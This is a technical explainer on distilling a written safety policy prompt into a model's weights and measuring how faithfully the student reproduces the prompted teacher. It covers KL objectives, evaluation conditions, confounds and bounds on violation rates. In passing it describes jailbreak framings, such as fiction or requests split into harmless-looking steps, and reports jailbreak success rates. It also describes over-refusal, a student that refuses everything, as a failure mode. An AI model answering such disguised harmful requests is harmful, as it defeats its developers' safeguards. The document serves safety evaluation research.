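# How faithfully context distillation reproduces the safety behavior of a policy-prompted model

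## The prompted teacher, the unprompted student and what counts as a gap

Context distillation trains a language model to behave without a particular prompt as it would with that prompt. Developers have used it with task instructions, worked examples and hints for games. When the prompt is a written safety policy, the question is whether the trained model, without the policy in its prompt, still refuses what the policy forbids and still answers what it allows.

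A language model takes in text, called its context, and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the context and repeating the process. Developers can change a model's behavior by changing its context or its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A policy prompt is a written safety policy or instruction that the developer puts in the context, ahead of the user's request.

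Real policy prompts go into some detail. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German documentation page that gives the prompt in English, includes a rule on illegal drugs. The model should give no guidance on making or dosing them, but it should describe overdose signs and dangerous interactions. A distilled model therefore has to reproduce both the refusal and the answer. The software developer Simon Willison compared this prompt with the previous model's and reports in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that it adds long rules on lyrics and on drawing copyrighted characters. He then tried one of the prompt's own examples, a request for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. The model declined to draw Sonic and offered a skateboarding axolotl, exactly as in the example. One trial on a case the prompt had already worked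 out is not much of a test, but it does show how directly a prompt can steer a model.

Developers also use prompts to fix safety problems. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models had regressed somewhat in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and addressed this largely by updating the system prompt of its chat service. The same weights run without that prompt lack the fix.

### Why put the policy into the weights

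A prompt takes up space in the context window and adds to the cost of every request. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), the Anthropic paper that introduced context distillation, used a 4,600-word prompt and models with a context window of 8,192 tokens. In the distillation runs, the prompt left room for only about 1,500 tokens of other text. Context windows have grown a great deal since, so saving space is now a weaker reason to distill a prompt. Cost is still a reason, though providers have reduced it by caching, or storing the processed prompt for reuse. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens, so a 6,000-token policy still costs as much per request as 600 uncached tokens, which is longer than many users' questions.

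There are other motives. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that a prompt slows the response and may expose sensitive instructions to users. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models follow a policy in the prompt less consistently as it gets longer and more complex, and that jailbreaks (requests written to get around a model's safeguards) still work against it.

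The prompt has advantages of its own, however. A developer can edit it in an afternoon and anyone can read it. Changing a distilled policy means training again, and nobody can read the policy back out of the weights. The only way to learn what survived the move is to compare the behavior of two models:

- The **teacher** is the model with the policy prompt in its context.
- The **student** is the model that developers train to behave like the teacher without the prompt.

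The base model, meaning the student before distillation and without the prompt, gives the starting point.

### The objective

Askell and colleagues wrote the training objective as

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

C is the context, here the policy prompt, and it stays fixed. X is the text that comes after it, drawn from a large corpus. The teacher is p₀(X|C), the probability that the initial model p₀ gives to this text when the policy comes before it. The student is p_θ(X), the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives to the same text with nothing before it. D_KL measures how far apart the two are. Training changes θ to reduce the loss L, while p₀ stays fixed. If the student starts as a copy of p₀, the loss at the first step is the difference the prompt makes.

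Nothing in the formula refers to harm. It would carry a foolish policy into the weights just as readily as a wise one.

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

with the sum running over every outcome x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a harmful request comes in and only two openings are possible, a refusal and "Sure". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the student 0.5 and 0.5. Taking the teacher as P gives 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Taking the student as P gives about 0.51. So the order matters, and a KL figure means little unless its author states which way round it runs. With the teacher first (forward KL), the heaviest penalty falls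 on a student that neglects things the teacher would probably write. With the student first (reverse KL), it falls on a student that writes things the teacher probably would not.

For a language model, the comparison runs token by token over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries, so trainers usually approximate it. Askell and colleagues stored the teacher's 50 most likely tokens at each position and grouped the rest into a fifty-first category. They also used their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, as the teacher for students of every size. For the smaller students, p₀ in the formula was therefore a much bigger model rather than their own starting point.

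Fine-tuning the model on the text of the prompt (training it a little further) is not a substitute for context distillation, as Askell and colleagues illustrate with a toy case. A model shown the list 1, 2, and so on up to 63 predicts with near certainty that 64 comes next, then 65. A model fine-tuned on that same list and given an empty context does not start with 64. If someone begins a count, it continues with high confidence, but however long the fine-tuning lasts, it does not come to predict 64 and 65 as the first tokens.

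Fine-tuning a model on a text C makes it more likely to produce texts like C, whereas prompting it with C conditions its output on C. A model fine-tuned on a safety policy therefore becomes better at producing policy documents, but it will not necessarily refuse requests the policy forbids. Context distillation aims to make the model behave as it would with the policy in its prompt.

### Who writes the training text

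The objective does not specify where X comes from. The options are usually called off-policy and on-policy. These terms come from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is a model's way of choosing its next step, and they are unrelated to safety policies.

In off-policy distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. In *Prompt Distillation*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, the teacher writes responses to a set of queries with the prompt in place, and the student then learns to predict those responses from the queries alone. Song and Zheng (2026) use a broader definition in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, counting any text that the current student did not write as off-policy. That definition also covers the corpus text of 2021, which the teacher only scored.

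The student trains on text the teacher wrote but must later continue its own, a problem that Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, and others call exposure bias. Suppose every answer the teacher writes to a harmful request opens with a refusal. The student gets plenty of practice at continuing refusals, but none of its training text shows how to continue if it opens its answer to such a request with "Sure".

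On-policy distillation covers such points by having the student write first. The student answers the request x without the policy, and the teacher, with the policy in its context, scores the answer token by token. In the notation used above, the objective of Ye and colleagues is

L(θ) = E[ (1/|y|) Σ_t D_KL( p_θ(·|x, y_<t) ‖ p_teacher(·|C, x, y_<t) ) ]

Here y is the student's answer, |y| is its length in tokens, and y_<t is the part before position t. E is the average over requests and over the answers the student writes. When the student starts with "Sure" and the teacher assigns that word a low probability, training makes the student less likely to start that way.

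This formula also puts the student first inside the KL, but that choice is separate from the choice to train on the student's text. For example, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, train on the student's text with an equal mixture of both orders.

Askell and colleagues first used the method to distill a prompt of fourteen invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant, none of which showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. The prompt was closer to a character than to a set of safety rules. On many of their evaluations, though not all, the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one. A year later, *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) turned the idea into a general training method. Its teacher and student start with identical weights and differ only in their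 prompts. The teacher gets detailed instructions and may write out its working, while the student learns to give the final answer from a much shorter prompt.

The on-policy versions appeared in 2026. Ye and colleagues applied theirs to system prompts for medical questions and for classifying harmful content. Fu and colleagues studied refusals, using a frozen copy of the model as the teacher. This teacher gets one instruction for harmful requests and another for harmless ones, so it relies on labels that nobody supplies in real use. A student might therefore match it closely without matching any prompted model that a developer could have deployed. Wu and colleagues come closest to the basic case, since they put a written safety policy in the teacher's context and leave it out of the student's.

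*EOPSA* (2026), a later method, keeps the on-policy scheme but argues against scoring the whole answer. One reason it gives is that a safety instruction changes the teacher's style as well as its safety, so much of the training signal concerns style. This is noise if the aim is only a safer model, but a student that ignored the teacher's style would be a less exact copy.

### Fidelity is not safety

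Fidelity is how closely the student matches the teacher, whether or not the teacher behaves well. The term comes from work on ordinary distillation, mostly with image classifiers. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished fidelity from the student's performance on new data. They found that students often differed considerably from their teachers even when they had the capacity to match them exactly. Some students were more accurate than their teachers, which Stanton and colleagues point out can only happen when distillation has partly failed, because a perfect copy would be exactly as accurate as its teacher. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) also found no significant correlation between how well language model students did on mathematical reasoning and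 how often they agreed with their teachers.

In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the teacher wrongly answers 8 of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 5 of the harmless ones, while the student refuses everything. The student's violation rate (the share of harmful requests that it answers against the policy) is 0%, compared with 8% for the teacher, so it would look like an improvement if tested only on harmful requests. But it is a poor copy, because it makes the same decision as the teacher on only 97 of the 200 requests, which are the 92 harmful ones that both refuse and the 5 harmless ones that the teacher wrongly refuses. Conversely, a student that exactly reproduces a teacher that often violates the policy has perfect fidelity but also repeats all of the teacher's violations.

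A student can fall short of its teacher. Snell and colleagues tested this on ten language tasks unrelated to safety, scoring answers by their overlap with reference answers. The model scored 9.0 without instructions and 43.4 with them. The distilled student scored 34.7, which is about three quarters of the improvement that the instructions gave. In a safety setting, a shortfall means that the student did not learn some of the protection the prompt provides.

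A student can also resist jailbreaks better than the prompted model. Testing a 7-billion-parameter model, Wu and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts from one test set succeeded 62% of the time against the base model, 33% with the policy in the prompt and 12% against the student. The comparison is a little loose because the teacher's weights were a running average of the student's and so changed during training. The student's greater resistance is good for safety, but it is still a gap in fidelity, because a developer who had tested and approved the prompted model would be releasing one that behaves differently.

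The easiest gap to miss is one that doesn't change the overall violation rate. Suppose teacher and student each give a forbidden answer to 10 of the same 100 harmful requests, with no overlap between the two sets of 10. The teacher fails when a request is framed as fiction, and the student fails when it is split into small, harmless-looking steps. Their violation rates are identical, yet they disagree on 20 requests, and the developer's list of the teacher's known weaknesses doesn't identify the student's. Only comparing their answers request by request would reveal this.

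## Setting up a fair comparison

When a student behaves differently from its teacher, the cause may be the distillation or some other difference between the two test runs. To tell these apart, a developer can run four conditions on the same held-out prompts (test prompts that played no part in the distillation). In the simplest case, teacher and student start from the same weights:

| Condition | Weights | Policy in the context |
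|---|---|---|
| Base | original | no |
| Teacher | original | yes |
| Student | distilled | no |
| Student with the prompt restored | distilled | yes |

Base and teacher share their weights, so any difference between them comes from the policy prompt, and that difference may not be an improvement. *UniSD* (2026), which presents a self-distillation method for general tasks, includes a similar check called "prompted-teacher control". The untrained model scored 80.5 on the coding test HumanEval without added context, and 76.2 or 73.8 with worked examples in the prompt. A student that copied those prompted answers perfectly would have become worse at coding, and comparing the student only with the base would not have shown why.

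Comparing the base model with the student shows what training changed, and comparing the teacher with the student measures the fidelity gap. The teacher and student differ in both weights and context, and in a perfect distillation the effects of these two differences cancel out.

The last condition puts the policy back in the student's context. Wang and colleagues point out that the usual training objective covers only the student's answers without the policy, so it doesn't control how the student behaves when the policy is restored. If the student then follows the policy better, distillation did not fully transfer it. If the student does worse, as in 8 of the 14 set-ups that Wang and colleagues tried, the policy text interferes with what the student has learned. This matters to a developer who plans to keep the prompt as a second layer of protection. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for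 Conversational Agents* (2025) uses a variation, putting a changed policy in the context to test whether a model can still follow a new policy or has only memorized the old one.

"Without the prompt" also needs a definition, because many chat models come with a default system prompt. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the base model and the students ran under a default prompt that introduces the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. This is a reasonable baseline, though the context isn't empty. If the policy prompt replaces the default one, the teacher differs from the base model in two ways, because it has the policy prompt and lacks the default. The template, meaning the fixed markers and wording around the user's message, may matter too. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation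 for Safety Alignment* (2026) investigates how the choice of template during distillation affects the student's safety. The simplest precaution is to save the exact text that goes into the model in each condition.

### The share of the gap closed

One number can sum up the first three conditions:

share of the gap closed = (base rate − student rate) / (base rate − teacher rate)

A student scores 0% if it violates the policy as often as the base model and 100% if it matches the teacher's rate. Suppose the base model violates the policy on 40% of harmful requests, the teacher on 8% and the student on 12%. The prompt lowered the violation rate by 32 percentage points and distillation lowered it by 28, so the student closed 28/32 of the gap, or 87.5%. The student still violates the policy 50% more often than its teacher, and over 10,000 harmful requests it would give 1,200 forbidden answers instead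 of 800.

The share also depends on how badly the base model behaved. If the base model's rate had been 80% and the other two rates had stayed the same, the share would be 94%, even though the gap between student and teacher would be unchanged.

The share rises above 100% when the student violates the policy less often than its teacher. The jailbreak success rates from Wu and colleagues (62% base, 33% teacher, 12% student) give a share of 172%. In the invented example, a student that refused everything would score 125%.

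When the prompt barely changes the base model, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes useless. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 498 questions about whether a text was offensive or hateful. They measured accuracy rather than violations, but the formula works the same way. The model scored 79.3% without the prompt and 79.9% with it, a difference of three questions. The student scored 78.5%, so its share of the gap closed is −133%. On 500 medical questions, the base model scored 71.2%, the prompted model 71.4% and the student 69.3%, which gives −950%. The prompted model got only one more medical question right than the base model, and if it had missed that question, the denominator would have been zero. These results show only that the student lost about one point on the first task and two on the second.

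Measurement errors grow in the same way. An error of one point in the student's rate moves the share by about 3 points if the prompt makes a difference of 32 points, and by 50 points if it makes a difference of 2.

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (Chaganti, 2026) uses this ratio for a small model that summarizes and labels news articles. The paper gives the absolute difference alongside each ratio and flags cases where teacher and base are close, which seems a sensible rule for safety work too. It also shows that one overall figure is not enough, because the student closed 58% of the gap in summary quality, but on individual checks the share ranged from 92% for length to 12% for faithfulness to the article, which Chaganti considers the one property such a system cannot compromise. For a safety policy, the equivalent would be a separate figure for each rule and another for over-refusal.

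### Checking that the teacher is worth copying

If the policy prompt has little effect, even a perfect copy of the teacher is not much use. Fu and colleagues therefore test candidate prompts before training, using a measure they call the teacher flip rate. The model answers each harmful request twice, once without the candidate prompt and once with it. The flip rate is the share of requests on which its answer goes from unsafe to safe:

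TFR(c) = (1/|Q|) Σ_i 1[ f(q_i) is unsafe and f(c, q_i) is safe ]

Q is the set of |Q| harmful requests, and q_i is one of them. The candidate prompt is c, and f gives the frozen model's answer when it always picks the most likely token. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, classifies each answer as safe or unsafe.

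Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate prompts that varied in strictness, length, framing, refusal style and whether they listed loopholes to close. They picked three, with low, medium and high flip rates, and used each to train three small models. The table gives each prompt's flip rate, followed by the trained models' rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

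| Model | Weak prompt | Medium prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11% → 73% | 71% → 11% | 78% → 5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19% → 42% | 58% → 16% | 66% → 9% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 9% → 76% | 35% → 40% | 54% → 35% |

Within each model, a higher flip rate always went with less harmful behavior after training. Fu and colleagues report this as a Spearman rank correlation of −1.00, using average harmfulness over three benchmarks. But each correlation rests on only three prompts. Three items can fall in just six orders, so a perfect correlation in the expected direction would occur by chance one time in six. The three models provide less evidence than three independent tests would, because they all got the same prompts and the flip rates ranked those prompts in the same order each time. The correlation might also reflect the prompts' wording as much as their flip rates, since the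 weak prompt is a single sentence, while the strong one explicitly rules out safer versions, academic discussion and partial answers. A more convincing test would train on many more of the 30 prompts.

A student that copies its teacher well should produce a pattern like this anyway. The unprompted Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful answers to 83% of the HarmBench requests. Subtracting the three flip rates from that figure gives harmful-answer rates of about 72%, 12% and 6% for the prompted teacher, close to the students' 73%, 11% and 5%. The estimate is rough because it ignores answers that the prompt turned from safe to unsafe, and it works less well for the other two models. Still, it suggests that the flip rate mostly measures how safe the teacher is, so a developer can't use it to predict how faithful the student will be.

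The flip rate also leaves out harmless requests, so a prompt that made the teacher refuse everything would get the highest possible score. On WildBenign, a set of harmless requests, Fu and colleagues' Qwen3-0.6B students refused 0.3% after training with the weak prompt and about a quarter after training with either of the other two, though the results varied a lot between runs. This suggests that over-refusal rose along with the flip rate, although Fu and colleagues write that it did not. Anyone choosing a teacher should also run it on harmless requests and count how many it newly refuses.

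### Confounds

Even with a good teacher and all four conditions, other choices can widen or narrow the measured gap. One is using a teacher larger than the student, which is common in distillation research. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* pairs an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher with a 3-billion-parameter student. Ye and colleagues mostly keep the sizes equal, but in one comparison of training methods they distill a safety prompt from a 7-billion-parameter teacher into a 3-billion-parameter student. The base model and the teacher then differ in both size and prompt, so the gap between them no longer measures the effect of the prompt alone.

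It also helps to run the large model without the prompt and the small model with it. The prompt may make the small model worse. Ye and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write notes on solving mathematics problems from its own attempts, and found that smaller models could do worse with those notes in their contexts. Using models of equal size doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *ThinkSafe* that two models of similar size can still favor different answers, so it is cleanest to start teacher and student from the same weights.

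Training also produces a series of checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, and researchers have to choose which to report. In their system-prompt experiments, Ye and colleagues saved one every 2 steps for 50 steps and reported the average test accuracy of the three that did best on the test set. This inflates the distilled model's score, because with only 500 test questions some checkpoints do better partly by chance. If all 25 were equally good and their errors independent, the top three would score about 3 points too high on average. The real effect is probably smaller, because checkpoints from one run resemble each other. The prompted teacher has only one set of weights, so its score isn't inflated in this way. Fu and colleagues also choose the checkpoint with the best safety score on the benchmarks they report.

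Wang and colleagues, who built on the code of Ye and colleagues, averaged the last three checkpoints regardless of how they scored. The two groups tested the same method on the same safety task, but the student beat its prompted teacher with every model Ye and colleagues tried and fell at least slightly short of it with every model Wang and colleagues tried. Their experiments also differed in the prompts and the number of training steps, so the choice of checkpoints is only one possible explanation. A separate validation set, used only to choose the checkpoint, would remove that explanation.

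Test prompts can be held out and still closely resemble the training prompts. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, built a safety training set from requests in WildJailbreak, a large collection that includes many jailbreak prompts. Fu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both train on requests from that set and use WildJailbreak as one of their tests. A student might do well there because it has seen similar attacks, which would be little evidence of how it handles requests that the policy covers but the training data does not. Fu and colleagues also measured the flip rate on HarmBench, another of their tests, so their choice of policy prompt depended on test data. A stricter approach would leave a whole topic out of training. For example, a developer could distill a policy without any requests about drugs, then test the student on the drug rule.

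Decoding settings, which control how a model picks each token, can make two runs of the same model disagree, even without distillation. The most important setting is temperature. At 0 the model always takes the most likely token, and higher values make its choices more random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. Across the five seeds, Llama 3.1 8B switched among refusing, partly answering and fully answering on 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. If the teacher and student run at different temperatures, some of the gap between them may come from the settings.

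A difference in sampling temperature would be hard to correct for afterwards, because the direction of its effect varies. Larsen found the fewest full answers to harmful requests at temperature 1, whereas Jiang and colleagues found that reasoning models became less safe as temperature rose. Part of that contrast may come from how safety was measured. One of Jiang and colleagues' measures counts a request as safe only if all five sampled answers are safe, so extra randomness alone can lower the score. They also found that forcing DeepSeek's R1 models to skip their written reasoning made them safer, so teacher and student should either both reason before answering or both skip the reasoning.

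Published settings aren't always clear. Fu and colleagues say in the main text that they measured harmful answers at temperature 0, but their appendix gives 0.6. Two of their figures for Qwen3-1.7B also conflict. They report that the unprompted model gave harmful answers to 63% of HarmBench requests, but that the strong prompt changed the answers to 66% of requests from unsafe to safe. A prompt can't change more unsafe answers than there were, so the two figures must come from different sets of answers or different ways of judging them.

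Finally, developers may filter the teacher's answers before the student trains on them. Lee and colleagues put an instruction to refuse in front of each harmful request, collected the model's answers and kept only those that Llama Guard judged safe. Meta used a reward model in a similar role for Llama 2. Filtering makes sense if the aim is a safe model, but it changes what the student learns to copy. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, the new target is

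π⁺(y|x) = π(y|x) / α(x) for answers the filter accepts, and 0 for all others

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the prompted teacher gives answer y to request x, and α(x) is the probability that its answer passes the filter. If 80% of the teacher's answers to a request pass, a student that learned the filtered target perfectly would still have a KL(student ‖ teacher) of −log 0.8, or about 0.22 nats. KL(teacher ‖ student) would be infinite, because the student would never give the rejected answers, which the teacher sometimes gives.

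In the earlier example, a perfect filter would remove the 8% of answers in which the teacher violates the policy. A student that learned only from the rest might have no violations and close 125% of the gap. It would be safer than the teacher because its training data excluded the teacher's failures. A developer would have to compare the student with the filtered answers as well as with the teacher to find out how well the distillation itself worked.

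Real filters also make mistakes. Jiang and colleagues found that Llama Guard matched human labels on 88% of 272 answers from reasoning models. Fu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their own comparison, which uses Llama Guard both to filter training data and to judge the finished models. If Llama Guard wrongly accepts a certain kind of harmful answer, the student can learn to give such answers and the test will probably miss them.

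## Measuring the distance between output distributions

A developer can compare the models' output probabilities as well as their answers. Suppose the student begins a forbidden answer one time in ten. A single sampled reply will probably be a refusal, but the student's output probabilities will show the 10% chance. KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, but researchers calculate it in several ways, so published KL figures are often not comparable.

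### The calculation

Measuring the KL between teacher and student takes five steps:

1. Take a test request and a written answer to it.
2. Run the teacher over the policy, the request and the answer, and run the student over the request and the answer. Neither model writes anything. Record each model's next-token probabilities at every position in the answer.
3. Work out the KL between the two sets of probabilities at each position.
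4. Add up the positions to get nats per answer, or average them to get nats per token.
5. Average over many requests.

Both models must process exactly the same answer tokens, or the positions won't line up. Fu and colleagues ensured this by inserting the safety prompt directly into the teacher's token sequence. They sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.6 but compared the models' raw probabilities, so their KL values describe the models at temperature 1 and would be different at 0.6.

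A version of step 3 that takes less computation uses only the token that appears in the answer and takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it. This estimate is right on average if the model that comes first in the KL wrote the answer, but it is noisy. Suppose each answer is a single yes-or-no token, and the student violates the policy 10% of the time and the teacher 1%. With the student first, a violating answer gives log(0.10/0.01), or 2.30, and a safe one gives log(0.90/0.99), or −0.10. The true KL is 0.144 nats, but with 100 answers the standard error would be about 0.07, half the true KL. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) recommends computing the exact KL at each position of the sampled text instead, which keeps the estimate unbiased and reduces its variance.

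Whether step 4 adds or averages matters a lot for safety. In the earlier example, the teacher refuses 90% of the time, the student refuses 50% of the time, and the forward KL (teacher first) is 0.37 nats. If that difference falls on the first token and the two models agree on the other 199, the total is still 0.37, but the average is less than 0.002 nats per token. That average looks like an excellent match, even though the student is five times as likely to start complying.

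### Which model comes first, and whose text

For the 1% and 10% violation rates, forward KL is 0.071 nats, reverse KL (student first) is 0.144, and symmetric KL, their average, is 0.108.

The answer in step 1 also has to come from somewhere, and published work differs on this as well. Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, trained students on answers that the prompted teacher had written, using forward KL. Others made different choices:

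| Calculation | Who wrote the text | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues, training | authors of a text corpus | teacher first |
| Bhargava and colleagues, training | teacher | teacher first |
| Ye and colleagues, training | student | student first |
| *EOPSA*, training | student | teacher first |
| Fu and colleagues, training | student | equal mixture |
| Fu and colleagues, measurement | base model | equal mixture |

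Some of these combinations have a property that the others lack. Let P and Q be the probabilities that two models give to whole answers y to the same request. Then

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = E_{y∼P} [ Σ_t D_KL( P(·|y_<t) ‖ Q(·|y_<t) ) ]

The right-hand side is the sum over positions, averaged over answers that P writes. The token-by-token sum therefore equals the divergence between whole answers only if the model that comes first in the KL also wrote the text. In the table, this holds for Bhargava and colleagues (teacher and teacher) and Ye and colleagues (student and student), although Ye and colleagues average over positions, so a developer would have to sum over positions instead. The other combinations can still be useful for training or for comparing models, but their totals aren't the distance between any two models' answers, and the bound on violation rates derived below doesn't apply to them.

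The choice of text also determines which situations the test covers, so measurement has its own form of exposure bias. If the teacher wrote the test answers, nearly all of them are refusals, and the test barely measures what the student writes after opening with "Sure". If the student wrote them, the test covers any such answers in full. Text from the base model is the same for every student, so a developer can use it to compare several students, but a well-trained student would rarely write such text itself.

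### Leaving out most of the vocabulary

Storing probabilities for a whole vocabulary at every position takes a lot of memory, so trainers usually keep only some of them. In 2021, Askell and colleagues kept the top 50 from a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and combined the rest into one remainder category. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) puts current vocabularies at 128,000 to 262,000 tokens and finds that recent work keeps probabilities for 10 to 128 tokens. Ye and colleagues kept the 256 tokens to which the student gave the highest probability.

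Choosing tokens by the student's probabilities makes sense for reverse KL, which weights each token by how likely the student is to write it. Suppose the teacher gives a refusal word a probability of 0.3, while the student gives it 0.0001 and the word falls outside the student's top 256. The word contributes only about −0.0008 nats to the reverse KL, so dropping it changes little, but it contributes 2.4 nats to the forward KL. A developer who stored only the student's top tokens and later used them to compute forward KL would miss the most important word in the comparison.

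The measured KL also depends on how the leftover probability is handled. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* describes the usual practice as keeping the teacher's top tokens and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a teacher's top 100 openings cover 99.99% of its probability and do not include "Sure", while a student starts with "Sure" 10% of the time and otherwise copies the teacher's proportions exactly. After rescaling, the two distributions are identical, so the KL is zero. If all other openings are instead grouped into a remainder category, the forward KL is about 0.10 nats and the reverse KL is about 0.60 nats.

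A remainder category is therefore safer, but it constrains only the total probability the student puts outside the top tokens, not which tokens receive it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) points out this limitation in its own setup, which keeps the top 20 tokens and one remainder category. The teacher might spread the remaining probability over thousands of harmless tokens while the student puts all of it on "Sure".

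Researchers disagree about how much truncation matters in practice. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* cites several studies in which it did no harm or even helped. It also cites one in which keeping 128 tokens made the result 0.11 nats worse, and another in which truncation kept 99.99% of the probability but dropped tokens critical to decisions about using tools. The tool-use result is more worrying for safety, because a rare violation may depend on such a token. For measurement, though, there is little reason to truncate, because a test set of a few hundred answers is small. Fu and colleagues used the full vocabulary for their 500.

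### What a small KL can hide

The example with violation rates of 1% and 10% shows how cheap a serious safety failure can be in nats. The forward KL over that yes-or-no event is

0.01·log(0.01/0.10) + 0.99·log(0.99/0.90) ≈ −0.023 + 0.094 = 0.071

and the reverse KL is

0.10·log(0.10/0.01) + 0.90·log(0.90/0.99) ≈ 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144

The student violates the policy ten times as often, yet the forward KL is less than a tenth of a nat.

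A harmless change of wording can produce a larger KL than a rise in violations. Suppose the teacher opens its refusals with "I can't" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, and the student does the reverse. Both refuse every time, so their violation rates are identical. The KL is 0.9·log 9 − 0.1·log 9, or 1.76 nats, about 25 times the forward KL in the violation example. A developer who ranked the two students by KL alone would choose the one with ten times the teacher's violations over the one that only words its refusals differently.

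Measurements on real models suggest that differences in wording account for much of the total KL. *EOPSA* compared a student with a safety-prompted teacher on the student's own text and found that about 8% of the tokens accounted for more than 80% of the KL. Changes it classified as irrelevant to safety made up 51.7% of the KL within that 8%. During training, the tokens it classified as safety-critical accounted for an average of only 7.3% of the KL over the whole answer.

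These shares, however, depend on a classification based on each model's most likely next token. If both models rank the same token first, *EOPSA* classifies the position as "consistent" and treats it as neutral for safety, even when their confidence differs. The first token of a response would be "consistent" for a teacher that refuses 99% of the time and a student that refuses 90% of the time if both usually began refusals with the same token. The method's ablation also suggests that some "consistent" tokens affect safety, since training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on them alone raised its average rate of safe responses from 54% to 79%. Wording therefore probably accounts for less of the KL than *EOPSA* reports, though still for much of it.

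### From KL to violation rates

Although KL can't say what changed, it does limit how much any particular behavior can have changed. Let A be any event that depends on the answer, such as "the answer violates the policy". The teacher's answers fall in A with probability p and the student's with probability q. The limit, known as Pinsker's inequality, is

|p − q| ≤ √( D_KL / 2 )

Wang and colleagues use this result to bound how far a student's behavior can shift when the prompt is added back, and it applies equally to a student and its teacher. One proof takes two steps and reduces the problem to an event with only two outcomes. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses the same approach.

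The first step is to sort all possible answers into those in A and those outside it. The KL between the resulting two-outcome distributions is kl(p, q) = p·log(p/q) + (1−p)·log((1−p)/(1−q)). Merging outcomes cannot increase a KL, because it removes any differences within a group, so kl(p, q) is at most the KL between the distributions over whole answers.

The second step is to show that kl(p, q) is at least 2(p − q)². Hold p fixed and look at the difference between the two as q varies:

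g(q) = kl(p, q) − 2(p − q)²

When q equals p, both terms are zero, so g is zero. The derivative of g with respect to q is

g′(q) = (q − p) · [ 1/(q(1−q)) − 4 ]

Since q(1−q) is at most 1/4, the bracket is never negative. So g decreases as q rises to p and increases afterwards, which makes its minimum g(p) = 0. Hence 2(p − q)² ≤ kl(p, q) ≤ D_KL, and dividing by 2 and taking the square root gives the inequality.

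If the KL over a whole answer is 0.02 nats, the violation rates differ by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. For a teacher that violates the policy 1% of the time, this allows a student rate of up to 11%, which isn't very reassuring. But the bound is loose for rare events. The bracket in the derivative is close to zero when q is near one half and large when q is small, so the simple formula gives away a lot at low violation rates. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives a tighter version for p below q:

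kl(p, q) ≥ (p − q)² / (2q)

With p at 1% and a forward KL of 0.02 nats, this caps the student's rate at 5.8%. A developer can get a tighter cap of 4.4% by skipping the second step and solving kl(0.01, q) = 0.02 numerically. If the 0.02 nats is a reverse KL, the cap is 3.6%.

Pinsker's bound becomes useless once small per-token differences add up. A KL of 0.02 nats per token comes to 4 nats over a 200-token answer. The bound then allows a difference of √2, or 141 percentage points, but two rates can't differ by more than 100. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which is better suited to large divergences, limits the difference to √(1 − e^(−D_KL)). *On f-Divergences* (2018) finds that Pinsker's bound is tighter only up to 1.594 nats. At 4 nats, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is 99 percentage points, which puts almost no limit on how safe or unsafe the student could be.

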